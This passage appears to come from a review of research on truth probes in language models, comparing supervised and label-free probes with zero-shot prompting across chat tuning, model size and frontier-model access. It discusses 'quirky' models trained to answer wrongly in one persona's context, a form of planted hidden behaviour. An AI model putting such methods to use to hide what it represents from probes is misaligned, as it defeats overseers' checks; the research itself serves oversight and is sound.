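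Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad tested base and chat versions of the same release for six models, so the effect of instruction tuning, the main part of chat training, can be separated from that of size. Averaged over these six models and the three subjects, the score for zero-shot prompting rose from 0.21 to 0.35 after chat training, while the SVM probe's score fell slightly from 0.90 to 0.89. The probe's lead shrank from 0.68 to 0.54, and about nine tenths of that change came from the improvement in zero-shot prompting.

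Chat training left the average zero-shot score of Qwen-2.5 7B unchanged but raised that of the 14B version by 0.12. Increasing model size also improved zero-shot prompting about twice as much in the chat versions of Qwen as in the base versions. Larger models may have more knowledge for chat training to bring out.

Instruction tuning does not shrink every probe's advantage, however. It also improved sAwMIL when the probe was trained on cities and tested on drugs and words. The probe's lead over prompting on those subjects grew in four of the six models, including both sizes of Qwen. For Qwen-2.5 7B, the lead grew from 0.29 to about 0.45 because the probe improved considerably while prompting performance hardly changed. The shrinking gap is therefore clearest when researchers have labels for the subject they test, since the probe is then already close to its maximum.

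None of this shows how chat training affects label-free probes. CCS has a smaller lead on UnifiedQA and T0 than on T5. That fits the idea that a probe adds less when the model's own answers are better, but UnifiedQA and T0 had also been trained on tasks similar or identical to those tested.

### Do larger models have more features that compete with truth?

A larger model may also represent more opinions, characters and political positions, and an unsupervised probe could pick up any of these instead of truth. If so, unsupervised probes would fall further behind supervised ones as models grow, even while the models' representation of truth became clearer.

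Alice's implied opinion misled many CCS probes on the 70-billion-parameter Chinchilla, but not on the smaller models that Laurito and colleagues tried. This is the main evidence that the gaps change with model size, but the models came from different developers, so the difference could have other causes.

The Llama 2 plots are partial evidence against this. In the 7-billion-parameter model, a competing feature, the presence of "eighty", stood out more than truth did. Marks and Tegmark suggest that models represent increasingly abstract concepts as they grow. Growth may therefore replace superficial competing features with subtler ones that are harder for researchers to notice, without necessarily making competing features more numerous or salient.

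Results from quirky models are a further hint that capability alone does not solve the problem. Mallen and colleagues also trained the label-free probes on all the data, including Bob's questions, instead of only Alice's easy ones. The share that CCS recovered fell from 54% to 15% on average, and from 67% to 23% on Mistral. This may be because the mixture gives the probes two sets of answers to find, Alice's and Bob's, but the researchers did not establish the cause.

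Canavan and colleagues ran their experiments on professors' opinions, political leaning and toxicity only with the 8-billion-parameter Llama. Repeating them with the 70-billion-parameter version would be a cleaner test of whether label-free probes become easier or harder to distract as models grow, because both models belong to the same family.

### Current frontier models

None of the three-way comparisons described here includes a current frontier model. The largest model tested is Llama 3.1 70B, which Meta released in 2024, and the within-family results for simple facts stop at 14 billion parameters. Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad caution that their findings may not extend to much larger models or to proprietary ones. Companies usually keep the weights of their strongest models private, so outsiders can prompt these models but cannot read their activations.

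Developers do not have this obstacle. Wen and colleagues, most of whom worked at Anthropic, trained two chat assistants based on Claude 4 Sonnet, one with a reward model trained on ICM labels and the other with a reward model trained on human labels. The two assistants scored about the same on average. The one trained without human labels did better on chat and safety, and worse on maths and coding, according to a reward model that Anthropic had built for Claude 4 Opus. The experiment compared two sources of training labels and did not test a linear probe.

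Outside researchers could still run all three methods on open models far larger than Llama 3.1 70B, such as DeepSeek-R1. Casademunt and colleagues studied that model through its answers to different prompts.
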